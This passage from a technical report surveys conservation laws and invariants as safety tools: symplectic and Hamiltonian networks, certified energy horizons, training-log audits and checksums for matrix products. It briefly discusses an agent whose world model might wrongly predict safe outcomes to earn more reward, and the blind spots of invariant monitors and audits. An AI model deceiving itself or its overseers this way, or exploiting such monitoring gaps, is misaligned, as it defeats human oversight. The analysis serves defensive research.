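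A tester who tries random torques will therefore see the energy barely drift, although the same motor can break the shelf within 68 time units if someone times its pushes. In AI safety, the timing could come from an attacker or from a training process that happens to reward the drift. Errors can also accumulate in one direction without an adversary, as they do under plain SGD for the squared length of weights that feed into a normalisation.

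### Functions that hardly vary

Whether a quantity h is exactly conserved doesn't depend on its units, but whether it is conserved within a fixed tolerance does. If we divide h by 1,000, a true exact law stays true and a false one stays false, but almost any quantity would then change by less than 0.001 per step.

An approximate invariant's small drift is useful only if it is small compared with the gap between the invariant's values at the starting states and at the unsafe ones. For the pendulum, g = 0.001 cos θ never changes by more than 0.002, even if the pendulum spins in full circles. But g is only 0.001 at the bottom of the swing and zero at the height of the shelf. While the pendulum's energy is at most 1, g can change by almost 0.0009 per time unit, so it guarantees safety for only about one time unit. Rescaling g does not lengthen that time, because it changes the drift and the gap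 by the same factor.

Computer searches for conservation laws can return false ones. A common method trains a small network to produce a number that stays constant along recorded trajectories, and the easiest way to do that is to produce the same number for every input. Wang adds a term to the training loss that penalises this solution. Ray (2026) warns in *From Data to Laws* that chaotic systems are another source of false laws. Ray's method accepts a formula only if it passes a strict threshold for constancy along each trajectory and varies enough between trajectories. On nine simulated systems, it found a law in all four that have one and none in the other five. However, Ray chose the type of formula to suit the system, such as logarithms for a predator-prey model. These checks use only sampled trajectories, so they can filter out bad candidates but not certify the ones that remain.

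Systems that have almost stopped changing cause the same confusion. Near the end of training, when the learning rate is very small, every smooth function of the weights is nearly constant from step to step.

### Errors that pass through several parts

If each part of a system conserves a quantity exactly, so does the whole system, however many parts it has. With approximate laws, each part can add its own error and magnify the errors of the parts before it. A part's *Lipschitz constant*, L, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs.

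Suppose ten parts in a row each add an error of up to 0.001 and each have L = 2. The error added by the last part stays at 0.001, but the one from the first part can double nine times. The total is

0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1.023,

which is about a hundred times the sum of the ten separate errors. With L = 1 the total would be at most 0.01.

We can bound a neural network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. This bound is valid but usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer magnifies the same difference as much as it can. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 600 million. If we learn a stand-in for the energy and convert it to energy with a function whose Lipschitz constant is L, a drift of δ in the stand-in allows a drift of up to Lδ in the energy, so the certified horizon shrinks by a factor of at least L when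 L is above 1.

### Symplectic integrators

Some systems do much better than the bound nδ suggests. The simplest examples come from computer simulations of mechanics. For small swings sin θ is close to θ, so the pendulum obeys θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ, with energy (θ² + ω²)/2. The most obvious simulation uses the old values of θ and ω to compute both new ones:

new θ = θ + hω,  new ω = ω − hθ,

where h is the length of a time step. This multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, an energy of 0.5 grows to more than 10,000 after 1,000 steps.

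Now change one detail, and use the new ω when computing θ:

new ω = ω − hθ,  new θ = θ + h × (new ω).

If the pendulum starts at the bottom with ω = 1, both methods raise the energy from 0.5 to 0.505 in the first step. But in the second simulation the energy stays between 0.476 and 0.526 forever. The reason is an exact law. Multiplying out shows that this method conserves

θ² + ω² − hθω,

which differs from twice the energy by at most a factor of h/2. The energy can drift only as far as this nearby quantity allows.

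The second method is a *symplectic integrator*, whose steps preserve a geometric structure shared by all frictionless mechanics. For more complicated equations than these, the nearby quantity is usually not exactly constant, but it changes extremely slowly. Giancarlo Benettin and Antonio Giorgilli proved in 1994 that the energy then stays close to its starting value for a time that grows exponentially with 1/h, where h is the step length. The system must be *Hamiltonian*, meaning that it has the structure of frictionless mechanics, and it must be described by analytic functions (functions that equal their own power series). The step length must also stay fixed and be short compared with the fastest oscillation, and the simulated motion must remain in a bounded region. Systems with friction are not Hamiltonian, and neither is ordinary gradient descent.

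### Nekhoroshev's theorem

The other important exception concerns real motion instead of simulations. In a set of n frictionless pendulums that swing independently, each pendulum has a constant *action*, a number that depends only on its energy, and an angle that gives its position in the swing. A system with n constant actions and n steadily turning angles is called *integrable*. If very weak springs of strength ε connect the pendulums, the actions change at a rate proportional to ε, so the changes could add up to about 1 after a time of about 1/ε.

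Nikolai Nekhoroshev proved in the 1970s that the actions of many such systems are far more stable. Leaving out constants, each action stays within about εᵇ of its starting value for a time of about

exp((1/ε)ᵃ),

where a and b are positive numbers. The springs pull one way and then the other as the pendulums swing, so nearly all their effect cancels. A very slow drift called *Arnold diffusion* may remain, and *Arnold diffusion and Nekhoroshev theory* (2021) describes the theorem as the main limit on its speed.

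Like the theorem about simulations, this one requires a Hamiltonian system with analytic functions, and ε must lie below a threshold. The integrable part must also be *steep*. Roughly, this means that a change in the actions must change the speeds of the angles enough to keep the disturbance from pushing in the same direction all the time. *Hamiltonian Systems: Stability and Instability Theory* (2008) gives an example by Herman in which this condition fails and an action drifts at the full speed ε. A similar one has the energy

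I₁²/2 − I₂²/2 + ε sin(φ₁ − φ₂),

with actions I₁ and I₂ and angles φ₁ and φ₂. The equations of motion are

I₁′ = −ε cos(φ₁ − φ₂),  I₂′ = ε cos(φ₁ − φ₂),  φ₁′ = I₁,  φ₂′ = −I₂.

The sum I₁ + I₂ stays constant and equals the rate at which φ₁ − φ₂ changes. If the sum starts at zero and φ₁ − φ₂ starts at 180 degrees, that difference never changes. I₁ then grows at the constant rate ε, because the disturbance's pushes never cancel, like those of the motor that always pushes in the direction of motion.

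The exponent a is what makes the theorem useless for large systems. Guzzo and Chierchia (2014), in *The Steep Nekhoroshev's Theorem*, proved that it can be

a = 1/(2nα₁α₂ ⋯ αₙ₋₂)

for n ≥ 3, where the α's measure steepness and are at least 1. In the best case, then, their formula gives a = 1/(2n). The table shows the guaranteed time for ε = 10⁻¹², with all the omitted constants set to 1.

| Number of actions n | Best exponent a | Guaranteed time |
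|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 5 | 1/10 | 8 million |
| 10 | 1/20 | 54 |
| 100 | 1/200 | 3.2 |

Simple accumulation gives a time of about 10¹² in every row, although it allows a larger change in the actions. Compared with this, the theorem gives a far longer time for three actions but no improvement for five. For 100 actions, it would give a longer time only if ε were below about 10⁻⁶³³. Including the omitted constants would not help, because the threshold that ε must stay below also shrinks as n grows.

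Special structure can avoid the problem. *Nekhoroshev type stability results for Hamiltonian systems with an additional transversal component* (2011) studies motion near a certain kind of equilibrium and obtains estimates that don't depend on how many dimensions the additional component has. Without such structure, even the best estimates for a given system are hard to compute. *Arnold diffusion and Nekhoroshev theory* reports that researchers had computed them for generic systems only in simple models with three degrees of freedom. A network with millions of weights is far outside that range, even if it is trained with Hamiltonian dynamics.

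### Rounding makes exact laws approximate

Computers usually store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so a program rarely obeys an algebraic identity exactly. In ordinary double precision this hardly matters, because each rounding changes a number by at most about 1 part in 10¹⁶, and a billion such changes can add up to about 1 part in 10 million. But developers often run neural networks in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

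Rounding also causes problems for verifiers, which mostly reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample the rules accepted. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its constraints exactly. The output may miss its constraints by up to 0.0001, but a counterexample that relies on this tolerance doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. Cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

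Rounding errors can break even a law designed for safety. The payment program described earlier tracks the amount spent, s, and the amount remaining, r, so that s + r always equals the agent's budget. Suppose the budget is £20 million and the programmer stores both numbers in single precision, which has 24 binary digits. Near 20 million, this format can represent only even numbers. When the agent spends £1, the computer rounds 19,999,999 back to 20,000,000, so r doesn't change. The program will therefore approve £1 purchases forever, although the proof that it can't overspend is correct for real numbers. Storing both amounts as whole numbers of pence, in a type that never rounds, makes the law exact again.

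## Can a conservation law be built in, and does it survive a learned representation?

Engineers can design a neural network so that some quantity stays constant during a rollout, whatever values the weights take. Most such networks predict how a physical system will move. But training determines which quantity stays constant, and it may not be the one that matters for safety.

### Hamiltonian and symplectic networks

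An ordinary network that predicts a pendulum's motion takes θ and ω as inputs and outputs their rates of change. It makes a small error at every step, so the simulated pendulum slowly gains or loses energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had the network output a single number H(θ, ω) instead, and computed the motion from its slopes:

θ′ = ∂H/∂ω,  ω′ = −∂H/∂θ.

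If H is the pendulum's true energy, these are the pendulum's true equations. Training adjusts the weights until the computed rates match the data. But for any weights at all,

H′ = (∂H/∂θ)θ′ + (∂H/∂ω)ω′ = (∂H/∂θ)(∂H/∂ω) − (∂H/∂ω)(∂H/∂θ) = 0.

Even a network with random weights conserves the H it computes. In a simulation of two bodies that attract each other, the trained network's error in total energy was several orders of magnitude smaller than an ordinary network's.

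A *symplectic network* doesn't compute an energy. It builds each step from operations that preserve areas in the plane of θ and ω, for example

new ω = ω + a(θ),  new θ = θ + b(new ω),

where a and b can be any learned functions. Each half of the step slides points parallel to one axis by a distance that depends only on the other coordinate. This changes the shape of a region but not its area. The symplectic integrator in the last section has this form, with a(θ) = −hθ and b(ω) = hω. But preserving area for all weights doesn't mean conserving energy for all weights, since the long-run stability of the energy also needs short steps and the other conditions given there.

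### Equivariant layers

Equivariant layers guarantee, for any weights, that rotating the input rotates the output, but that isn't enough to guarantee a conservation law. Suppose a network predicts that the force on a particle is −v, where v is its velocity. Rotating v also rotates the force, so the prediction is equivariant, but the force is a drag that reduces the particle's angular momentum toward zero.

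*Exact conservation laws for neural network integrators of dynamical systems* (Müller, 2022) builds rotational symmetry into a learned Lagrangian, L, so that Noether's theorem applies. For a particle with position q and velocity v, the network's first layer computes ‖q‖², ‖v‖² and q·v, and passes only these to the later layers. Rotations leave all three unchanged, so L is rotationally symmetric whatever the network's weights. The motion then conserves q × ∂L/∂v. This equals the true angular momentum, mq × v for a particle of mass m, only if the network has learned the right L.

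Müller tested the method on an elongated orbit around a fixed centre for a little over four revolutions. Without the special layer, the error in the true angular momentum reached about 100 per cent before the halfway point, and the simulation then became unstable. With the layer, the error stayed below 0.1 per cent. The proof covers only the learned quantity, so the small error in the true angular momentum is an experimental result.

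### Projection and exact steps

If we have a formula for a quantity V that should stay constant, we can correct the predictions of any network. Let f be the rate of change that the network predicts for the state x, and remove the part of f that points along V's gradient:

x′ = f − (∇V·f / ‖∇V‖²) ∇V.

Then V′ = ∇V·x′ = ∇V·f − ∇V·f = 0 wherever ∇V isn't zero. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) uses a matrix version of this formula to handle several quantities together. When nobody knows a formula for the quantities, it has neural networks learn them.

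The correction is exact only in continuous time. A finite step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle, and in the same way a finite step along x′ leaves the level set of V. One solution is to move the state back to the level set after each step. Another is to replace the gradient by a *discrete gradient*, a vector G that depends on both the old state x and the new state y and satisfies

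G·(y − x) = V(y) − V(x).

For small swings of the pendulum, with V = (θ² + ω²)/2, the average of the old and new states is a discrete gradient. Using it in the equations of motion gives

new θ = θ + h(ω + new ω)/2,  new ω = ω − h(θ + new θ)/2.

The step y − x is at right angles to G, so V stays exactly the same for any step length h. But the new values appear on both sides of the equation, so the computer has to solve a system of equations at every step. *FINDE* (2022) applies discrete gradients to quantities that a network has learned, and proves that each one keeps its value from step to step, though rounding still causes a tiny drift.

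According to *Projection methods and discrete gradient methods for preserving first integrals of ODEs* (2013), a method that preserves both the energy and the symplectic structure must reproduce the exact motion, except possibly its timing, so an engineer has to choose which of the two to preserve.

All these methods enforce the chosen law even when it is false. Suppose a network has correctly learned that friction slows a pendulum, and it predicts ω′ = −c at the bottom of the swing, where ω = 1. Projection onto the energy's level set changes this to ω′ = 0, so the simulated pendulum never stops. Greydanus and colleagues found the same problem with data from a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy while their network's prediction roughly conserved it.

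### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

Many researchers take the simpler approach of adding a penalty to the training loss, such as λ(V(new x) − V(x))² averaged over the training examples. This doesn't rule out any setting of the weights, so training can still produce a network that lets V drift somewhat in exchange for better predictions. The penalty also covers only the states in the training data, and even when its average is very small, V can change a lot at a rare state.

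In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested a penalty for violating symplectic structure. The penalty gave no real improvement on long rollouts, even at the best strength they found. In some systems, the networks with the smallest violations made worse predictions.

The sequence predictors of Alet et al. improve on a training penalty by also applying it to each new prediction. For each new input, the program makes a prediction, measures how much the learned quantity varies along it, and adjusts the weights by one gradient step to reduce this variation. One step doesn't bring the variation to zero, so conservation still isn't guaranteed, but allowing some variation can help. On the real pendulum with friction, this method predicted better than a Hamiltonian network, which has to conserve energy fully.

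| Method | What it guarantees for any weights | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers | Transforming the input transforms the output to match | There may be no conserved quantity |
| Hamiltonian network | Constant learned energy, in continuous time | The learned energy may be wrong, and finite steps cause drift |
| Symplectic network | Preserved areas, or their counterpart in higher dimensions | Energy may change |
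| Symmetric Lagrangian | Constant learned momentum, in continuous time | The learned momentum may be wrong, and finite steps cause drift |
| Projection of the rate of change | Constant V, in continuous time | V may be the wrong quantity, and finite steps cause drift |
| Discrete gradient | Constant V at every step | V may be the wrong quantity |
| Penalty in the loss | Nothing | V may change |

### Conserving the wrong energy

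A Hamiltonian network can fit its data well and still conserve the wrong quantity. Take small swings with true energy H = (θ² + ω²)/2, and suppose the network has learned

Ĥ = (θ² + 1.1ω²)/2.

A simulation that starts at the bottom with ω = 1 keeps Ĥ at 0.55 forever. The true energy oscillates between 0.5 and 0.55, and the simulated pendulum swings about 5 per cent too far.

In this example the error never grows, and we can see why by writing e for the difference Ĥ − H. Because Ĥ doesn't change,

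H(xₙ) − H(x₀) = e(x₀) − e(xₙ).

The true energy therefore cannot drift by more than the range of e over the states the simulation can reach, however many steps it takes. So exactly conserving the wrong energy is still useful if we can bound that range.

But training doesn't bound e. The network learns from rates of change, which depend only on the slopes of Ĥ. If the slopes are wrong by 0.01 everywhere, e can differ by 1 between two states that are 100 units apart. Gruver and colleagues found that the true energy drifted roughly in proportion to time in both Hamiltonian and unconstrained networks. At equal prediction error, the Hamiltonian networks were no better at conserving the true energy.

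This comparison could hide a benefit of conserving energy if conservation is what makes the predictions accurate. Gruver and colleagues therefore also gave an unconstrained network another feature of mechanics, that forces change velocity and velocity changes position. This network had no conservation law, but it closed most of the gap with Hamiltonian networks. The remaining gap appeared in systems described by angles, where the energy has a simpler formula than the forces.

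### Searching for something constant

When nobody knows the formula for the conserved quantity, researchers can search for one with a network, as in the last section, but many formulas stay nearly constant as the system moves. For an ideal pendulum, Alet and colleagues generated 41,460 candidate formulas, and 210 of them passed a test for being approximately conserved. They chose the one that most improved predictions, which was p² − 2.99 cos q, where q is the angle, p is the momentum, and the correct coefficient is 3.

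In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) searched for a conserved quantity in simulated projectiles, pendulums and masses on springs. Their network mapped each state to one number. The loss penalised any change in this number between neighbouring time steps, and an extra term kept the network from giving every trajectory the same number. They measured R² between the output and the true energy, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none.

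| System | R² without energy labels | R² with energy labels at the start of each trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.711 | 0.997 |
| Pendulum | 0.0006 | 0.997 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0002 | 0.996 |

The network found the energy reliably only when the researchers supplied energy labels. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that many conserved quantities exist and that the labels select the right one. This explanation makes sense for the projectile, whose horizontal velocity is also conserved. But for a swinging pendulum, every continuous conserved quantity is a function of the energy, so an R² near zero suggests that the network's output may not have been conserved. Their loss makes that possible because it barely penalizes slow drift. If the output rises steadily by 1 over a 200-step trajectory, it changes by only 0.005 per step, and the squared penalty is 0.000025.

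A simpler model, which could only combine a few given formulas, made a more misleading mistake. After a short training run on the pendulum, it had learned mostly the ω² term, which is the kinetic energy. Kinetic energy changes throughout the swing, yet the learned quantity had an R² of 0.78 with the total energy. Longer training with more data raised the R² to 0.9998.

Bukowski and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to predict the next state by gradually removing noise. After every step, they nudged the state towards the level set of a learned energy. The pendulum predictions had a mean squared error of only 0.00034, but the standard deviation of the energy along each trajectory was 36,000 times as large as in the training data. For the other two systems, the ratios were 7,500 and 23,000.

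These ratios make the failure look worse than it was. The true energy is constant, so the denominator is just the simulator's numerical error, and a more precise simulator would have given a larger ratio for the same model. Energies in the pendulum data could differ by up to about 14. The standard deviation of the model's energy was 0.023, about 0.2 per cent of that range, although each trajectory lasted only one simulated second. The experiment still shows that nudging the state towards a learned level set doesn't enforce conservation. It was a Yale course project with one training run per condition, so the exact numbers could change in a repeat.

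### Preferences that are invariant by design

In a 2024 post, the CyberCat Institute proposed building an AI system's preferences into its architecture. The system would act to bring about or avoid states of the world that its designer had chosen, "no matter what it learns". The idea came from a preprint on *categorical deep learning*, which generalises equivariant networks from symmetries to many other kinds of structure, such as the grammar of a programming language. The project had no funding, and the post doesn't describe a working architecture. The first task would have been to study how the preferences behind a system's actions relate to the loss that training minimises.

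Suppose an agent has a learned model that predicts the result of each available action, and a fixed program removes every action whose predicted result is in a set of forbidden states. Whatever the model's weights are, the agent never takes an action that the model predicts will lead to a forbidden state. But with some weights, the model predicts a permitted result for every action, so the guarantee holds even though the agent can take any available action.

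The guarantee covers the agent's prediction of the world, just as a Hamiltonian network's guarantee covers its learned energy. The CyberCat post recognises that the agent can be only as safe as its internal model is accurate, and that an agent might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain. Training could encourage this, because an agent whose model wrongly predicts safe results has more actions to choose from and may earn more reward. The post's main answer is to learn the world model separately from the pursuit of reward, as some reinforcement learning methods already do. It also mentions writing the world model by hand, which it calls a monumental task.

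### Certifying the decoded energy

Many prediction systems work from observations, such as images, rather than from positions and velocities. An *encoder* turns each observation into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. A second network advances the latent state step by step, and a *decoder* turns it back into an observation. A quantity that stays constant as the latent state changes may have little to do with the physical energy.

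Wang deals with this by certifying the energy of the decoded state. At each step, we decode the latent state, read off the position and velocity, and put them into the known formula for energy. The certificate then gives the number of steps for which the prediction stays close to the correct energy level:

horizon = (mε − ε₀)/δ, rounded down.

Here δ is the largest change in the decoded energy in one step, and ε₀ is the error in the decoded energy at the start. The tolerance ε is how far the state may stray from the correct level set. The factor m is the smallest slope of the energy in the region considered, and it converts this distance into an energy. With m = 0.5, ε = 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the horizon is 8 steps. Because m must be positive, the region can't include states where the energy is flat, such as a pendulum hanging at rest.

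When the observations are images, reading the position and velocity from the decoder's output adds another error, which we subtract from mε along with ε₀. The error budget therefore has three parts, for the encoding, the readout and the dynamics. This split helps an engineer decide what to fix, since a better dynamics network can't help if the encoding error alone exceeds mε.

### How a learned invariant can count

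Wang also trains a network C to output a number that stays constant, without giving it the energy. The loss penalises changes in C along the model's own rollouts and along real trajectories. Before C can support a certificate, we need a calibration function g that converts it into energy. If the converted value g(C) is always within η of the decoded energy, if g has a slope of at most L, and if C changes by at most δ_C per step, then the decoded energy changes over n steps by at most

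2η + Lnδ_C.

The second term is the converted drift from the last section, and the first adds the conversion error at the start and the end.

Wang tried several types of calibration on the pendulum. A smooth increasing curve with slopes between about 0.24 and 0.61 gave an average horizon of 5.1 steps at ε = 1. A curve that only had to be non-decreasing could contain jumps, so its slope reached about 100 and the horizon fell to zero. Wang also requires the slope to stay above a positive minimum. The bound doesn't need this, but it rules out a flat calibration, which would assign the same energy to different values of C.

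A straight line fitted worse than the smooth curve but gave a longer average horizon, at 10.1 steps. Wang attributes this to the line's small slope. But a valid bound already accounts for the worse fit through η, so the straight line was the better choice by the certificate's measure. The horizon also depended heavily on the random start of training. With the smooth curve, two of the eight runs had a horizon of zero and one reached 18 steps.

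If an exact law keeps C constant, then δ_C = 0, and the formula gives an unlimited horizon as long as 2η is within the tolerance. Wang recommends combining built-in symplectic structure with an explicit calibration, but the experiments test the two separately.

### Results

Wang compared an unconstrained network with symplectic networks and networks that use a learned invariant. The systems were a pendulum, a planet orbiting a star (the *Kepler problem*), a linear oscillator and a *Duffing oscillator*, whose potential energy has two low points. The table gives the certified horizons in steps.

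| Coordinates | System | Runs | Tolerance ε | Unconstrained | Symplectic | Learned invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Kepler | 5 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 6 | – |
| Learned | Pendulum | 8 | 1 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
| Learned | Duffing | 8 | 1 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 31.9 |
| Learned, from images | Pendulum | 10 | 2 | 0 to 1 | – | 0 to 3 |

When the network received the planet's position and momentum directly, the typical change per step, in energy and angular momentum combined, was about 6.5 times smaller with symplectic structure than without it. Wang reports a horizon of at least one step in all 5 symplectic runs and in none of the 5 unconstrained ones.

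This advantage disappeared when an encoder produced the coordinates. The symplectic networks performed about as well as the unconstrained one on the pendulum, and slightly worse on the Duffing oscillator. The learned invariant extended the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 on the pendulum and 2.3 on the Duffing oscillator. On both systems it beat the unconstrained network in 7 of 8 runs. If the two were equally good, it would win at least 7 runs about 3.5 per cent of the time. On the linear oscillator, all the methods performed about equally.

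Symplectic structure depends on the coordinates. A frictionless pendulum preserves areas in the plane of its angle θ and angular velocity ω. If an encoder replaces ω by ω + ω³, it stretches some parts of the plane more than others, and the true motion no longer preserves areas in the new coordinates. So a network that must preserve areas can't reproduce the motion exactly. The encoder could learn suitable coordinates, but nothing in the design requires it to.

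With images, the learned invariant gave a horizon of at least one step in 9 out of 10 runs, compared with 4 out of 10 for the unconstrained network. Wang first excluded states where the decoder was unreliable, which were at most 2.3 per cent of the calibration points in any run with the learned invariant. The certificate doesn't cover these states, so it fails if a prediction enters one. The median change in decoded energy was 0.237 per step. In the units of our pendulum, which had to stay between an energy of 0.5 and the shelf at 1, two steps of that size would use up almost all of the margin.

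The Kepler test in learned coordinates failed. Near the star, the potential energy −1/r has a slope of 1/r², so at r = 0.1 an error of 0.01 in the distance changes the energy by about 1. The encoding error alone used up the whole error budget, and quadrupling the number of latent variables reduced the encoding error by a factor of only about 1.2. Expressing the energy and angular momentum in other variables reduced the error by a factor of 2.8, but the horizon was still zero. The symplectic network conserved its own learned energy quite well, with a change of 0.034 per step, but this energy didn't match the true energy or angular momentum.

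### How much the certificates prove

Wang's worst cases are estimated from calibration points, and for the Kepler problem in learned coordinates the reported encoding errors are 95th percentiles, which 5 per cent of the points exceed. By this report's definition, the results are therefore evidence rather than certificates. The networks are small enough that a neural network verifier might prove a bound on δ, but nobody has reported trying.

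Even if we accept the estimates, the horizons are short. In the Kepler problem with known coordinates, each step lasts 0.02 time units, so the longest horizon in the table covers 0.12. In the usual units, a planet at distance 1 takes about 6.3 to complete an orbit. Halving the step length raised the longest horizon from 6 steps to 14, mostly because the steps were shorter. The time covered rose only from 0.12 to 0.14.

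The paper also has some inconsistencies. Its methods section gives three runs for the Kepler problem, while the results use five. According to an appendix, Wang later extended the three runs to five, and both versions support the same conclusion. The same appendix lists a horizon of one step for the unconstrained network at ε = 4, so the count of 0 out of 5 is too low by the paper's own definition. It also reports that a single early run on the linear oscillator showed a 2.2-fold gain for the learned invariant, which disappeared in eight runs. This is a good reason for caution about other experiments that rely on one run.

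Wang's certificate shows only that a prediction stays near the right energy level, so a long horizon doesn't mean the predictions are accurate. For example, a network that predicts that nothing moves conserves energy perfectly, so δ is zero and its horizon is unlimited. The certificate has to be combined with a separate test of where the system is on its energy level.

The method requires a formula for the quantity that matters and a reliable way to read its inputs from the decoded state. We have both for a pendulum. For the agent with a £100 budget, the formula is s + r = 100, and we would have to read s and r from the payment records instead of the agent's estimate of what it has spent.

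## Can invariants be used to monitor a model in training or in use?

Suppose a program adds s and r from the payment records after every purchase and raises an alarm if the total isn't £100. If the alarm goes off, a record is wrong or money moved outside the rules. But the alarm won't go off if an agent spends £20 on the wrong thing, because the total is still £100.

Engineers already run invariant checks on computer chips and in water treatment plants, and an auditor could run one on a training log. Researchers have also built monitors for language models that look similar but work on a different principle.

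### Training logs

An auditor can recompute the drift in one training step from its formula. The two checks below are inferences from that formula and the rescaling symmetry, not an established auditing method.

Suppose the developer's log claims the gradient step worked out earlier for the single ReLU neuron, which starts from w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 with gradients g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 2 and lowers the balance from 3 to 2.97. If the next saved weights are 1.9 and 0.9, their balance is 2.80, so the update was not the one in the log. (The simplified Adam rule would have produced these weights.)

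The other check uses w₁g₁ = w₂g₂, which holds under every optimiser. If the logged gradients had been 1 and 1.5, the two sides would be 2 and 1.5, and no batch of data could have produced those gradients. This check requires logging the gradients before the optimiser processes them.

The balance is useful to an auditor when the log has to be small. For a neuron with 4,096 ingoing and 4,096 outgoing weights, the log would need only the balance and the squared lengths of two gradient vectors at each step. But this test can miss an unlogged edit. If the edit rotates the neuron's ingoing weight vector without changing its length, it changes what the neuron computes but not the balance. An auditor who has all the old weights, new weights and gradients can instead recompute the whole update, which is a stricter test and works for any training rule.

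Rounding also limits the test. With η = 0.001 and gradients of about 0.01, the predicted change in the balance is at most about 10⁻¹⁰, while single precision can round a number near 1 by 6 × 10⁻⁸. In practice, the auditor would check that the balance stayed constant to within rounding error. This would still reveal an unlogged change of w₁ from 2 to 2.001, which changes the balance by 0.004.

Both relations hold for every batch, so a developer who trains on forbidden data and logs the true gradients passes both checks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in *federated learning*, where several organisations train a shared model and send a coordinator only their changes to the weights. The coordinator can't tell whether an update was computed from real or invented data.

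To check that a gradient came from particular data, someone has to recompute it from that data. Proof-of-learning does this for a sample of training steps, but the developer must show the auditor the data for those steps. A cryptographic proof of the entire training run could keep the data secret, but Nijsse and colleagues consider it too expensive.

### Checksums for matrix products

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without any error message. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, notes that Google traced such errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores, and that Meta found them across its fleet of machines. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and in 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced a way to check one with little extra computation.

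Take the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

These must be the column sums of the product AB, which we haven't computed yet. The product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns do add up to 62 and 72.

Now suppose a fault turns the 50 into 54. The second column adds up to 76 instead of 72, which reveals the error. We can predict the row sums in the same way, by multiplying A by the row sums of B. They should be 41 and 93, but the second row adds up to 97. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and it is 4 too large, so the computer can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

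Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 69 billion steps, while predicting and checking one set of sums takes about 50 million.

Whole-number arithmetic is exact as long as the numbers fit in memory, so any difference between the predicted and actual sums proves that the multiplication or the check went wrong. Equal sums don't prove that the product is right. For example, all four entries of the matrix [[20, 21], [42, 51]] are wrong, but its row and column sums are correct. Giving each row a random weight before adding makes such coincidences rare. If each weight is one of a million whole numbers, a wrong product passes with probability at most one in a million, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

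Neural networks mostly use rounded numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, but adding the two ones first gives 258. The predicted and actual sums of a matrix product combine the same numbers in different orders, so they can differ even when the chip is working correctly. With rounded numbers, the check therefore needs a threshold for how large a difference counts as an error.

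The usual formula for the threshold multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the rounding unit of the number format, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in single precision but about 32 in bfloat16. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) therefore reports a test in single precision, after the same check in bfloat16 raised false alarms on healthy machines. According to Khosla, the single-precision test missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines.

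Khosla instead set a threshold for bfloat16 from measurements. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one type of chip, recorded about 80 million differences between predicted and actual row sums, and fitted a curve to the largest ones, then used the curve to choose a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. That rate is an extrapolation, since 20,000 multiplications are too few to measure it.

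To measure how often the check misses errors, Khosla flipped bits in products after they were computed. A bfloat16 number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a few fraction bits. The table shows the percentage of 200 trials in which the check detected the change.

| Flipped bits | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69 | 89.5 | 98 |
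| Sign | 78 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Upper fraction digits | 5 | 8.5 | 12 |
| Lower fraction digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, or 76 per cent, below the 90 per cent target Khosla had set before collecting any data. The study used random matrices and artificial faults, so we can't infer from it how many real faults the check would catch.

An earlier version of the analysis also counted some of the largest faults as misses, because they produced results that weren't finite numbers and the program's comparison of these results with the threshold returned "false". *ATTNChecker* (2024), which applies checksums to attention during training, describes a related problem. Older methods locate an error by dividing one checksum difference by another, which fails when either difference is infinite.

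*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates a separate threshold for each row from the average and spread of the numbers in the matrices. It caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits of a bfloat16 number, but at most 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit. Khosla's lower figure for the highest bits comes from different matrices, hardware and thresholds. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, or in 5,379 multiplications with the language model GPT-2. On Ascend AI chips, the protected multiplications took 12 per cent longer on average, while Gao and colleagues put the overhead of doing every calculation twice at more than 200 per cent.

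Because a language model can tolerate small errors, *ReaLM* (2025) uses the size and frequency of errors to repeat a calculation only when they would noticeably harm the model's output. Khosla points out that its multiplications use whole numbers. Every difference is therefore a real fault, and the threshold only determines which faults are worth fixing.

A checksum alarm signals a fault in the hardware or the software running on it. It can't detect deception, because a model trained to deceive its users multiplies its matrices as correctly as an honest one.

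### Mass balance in a water plant

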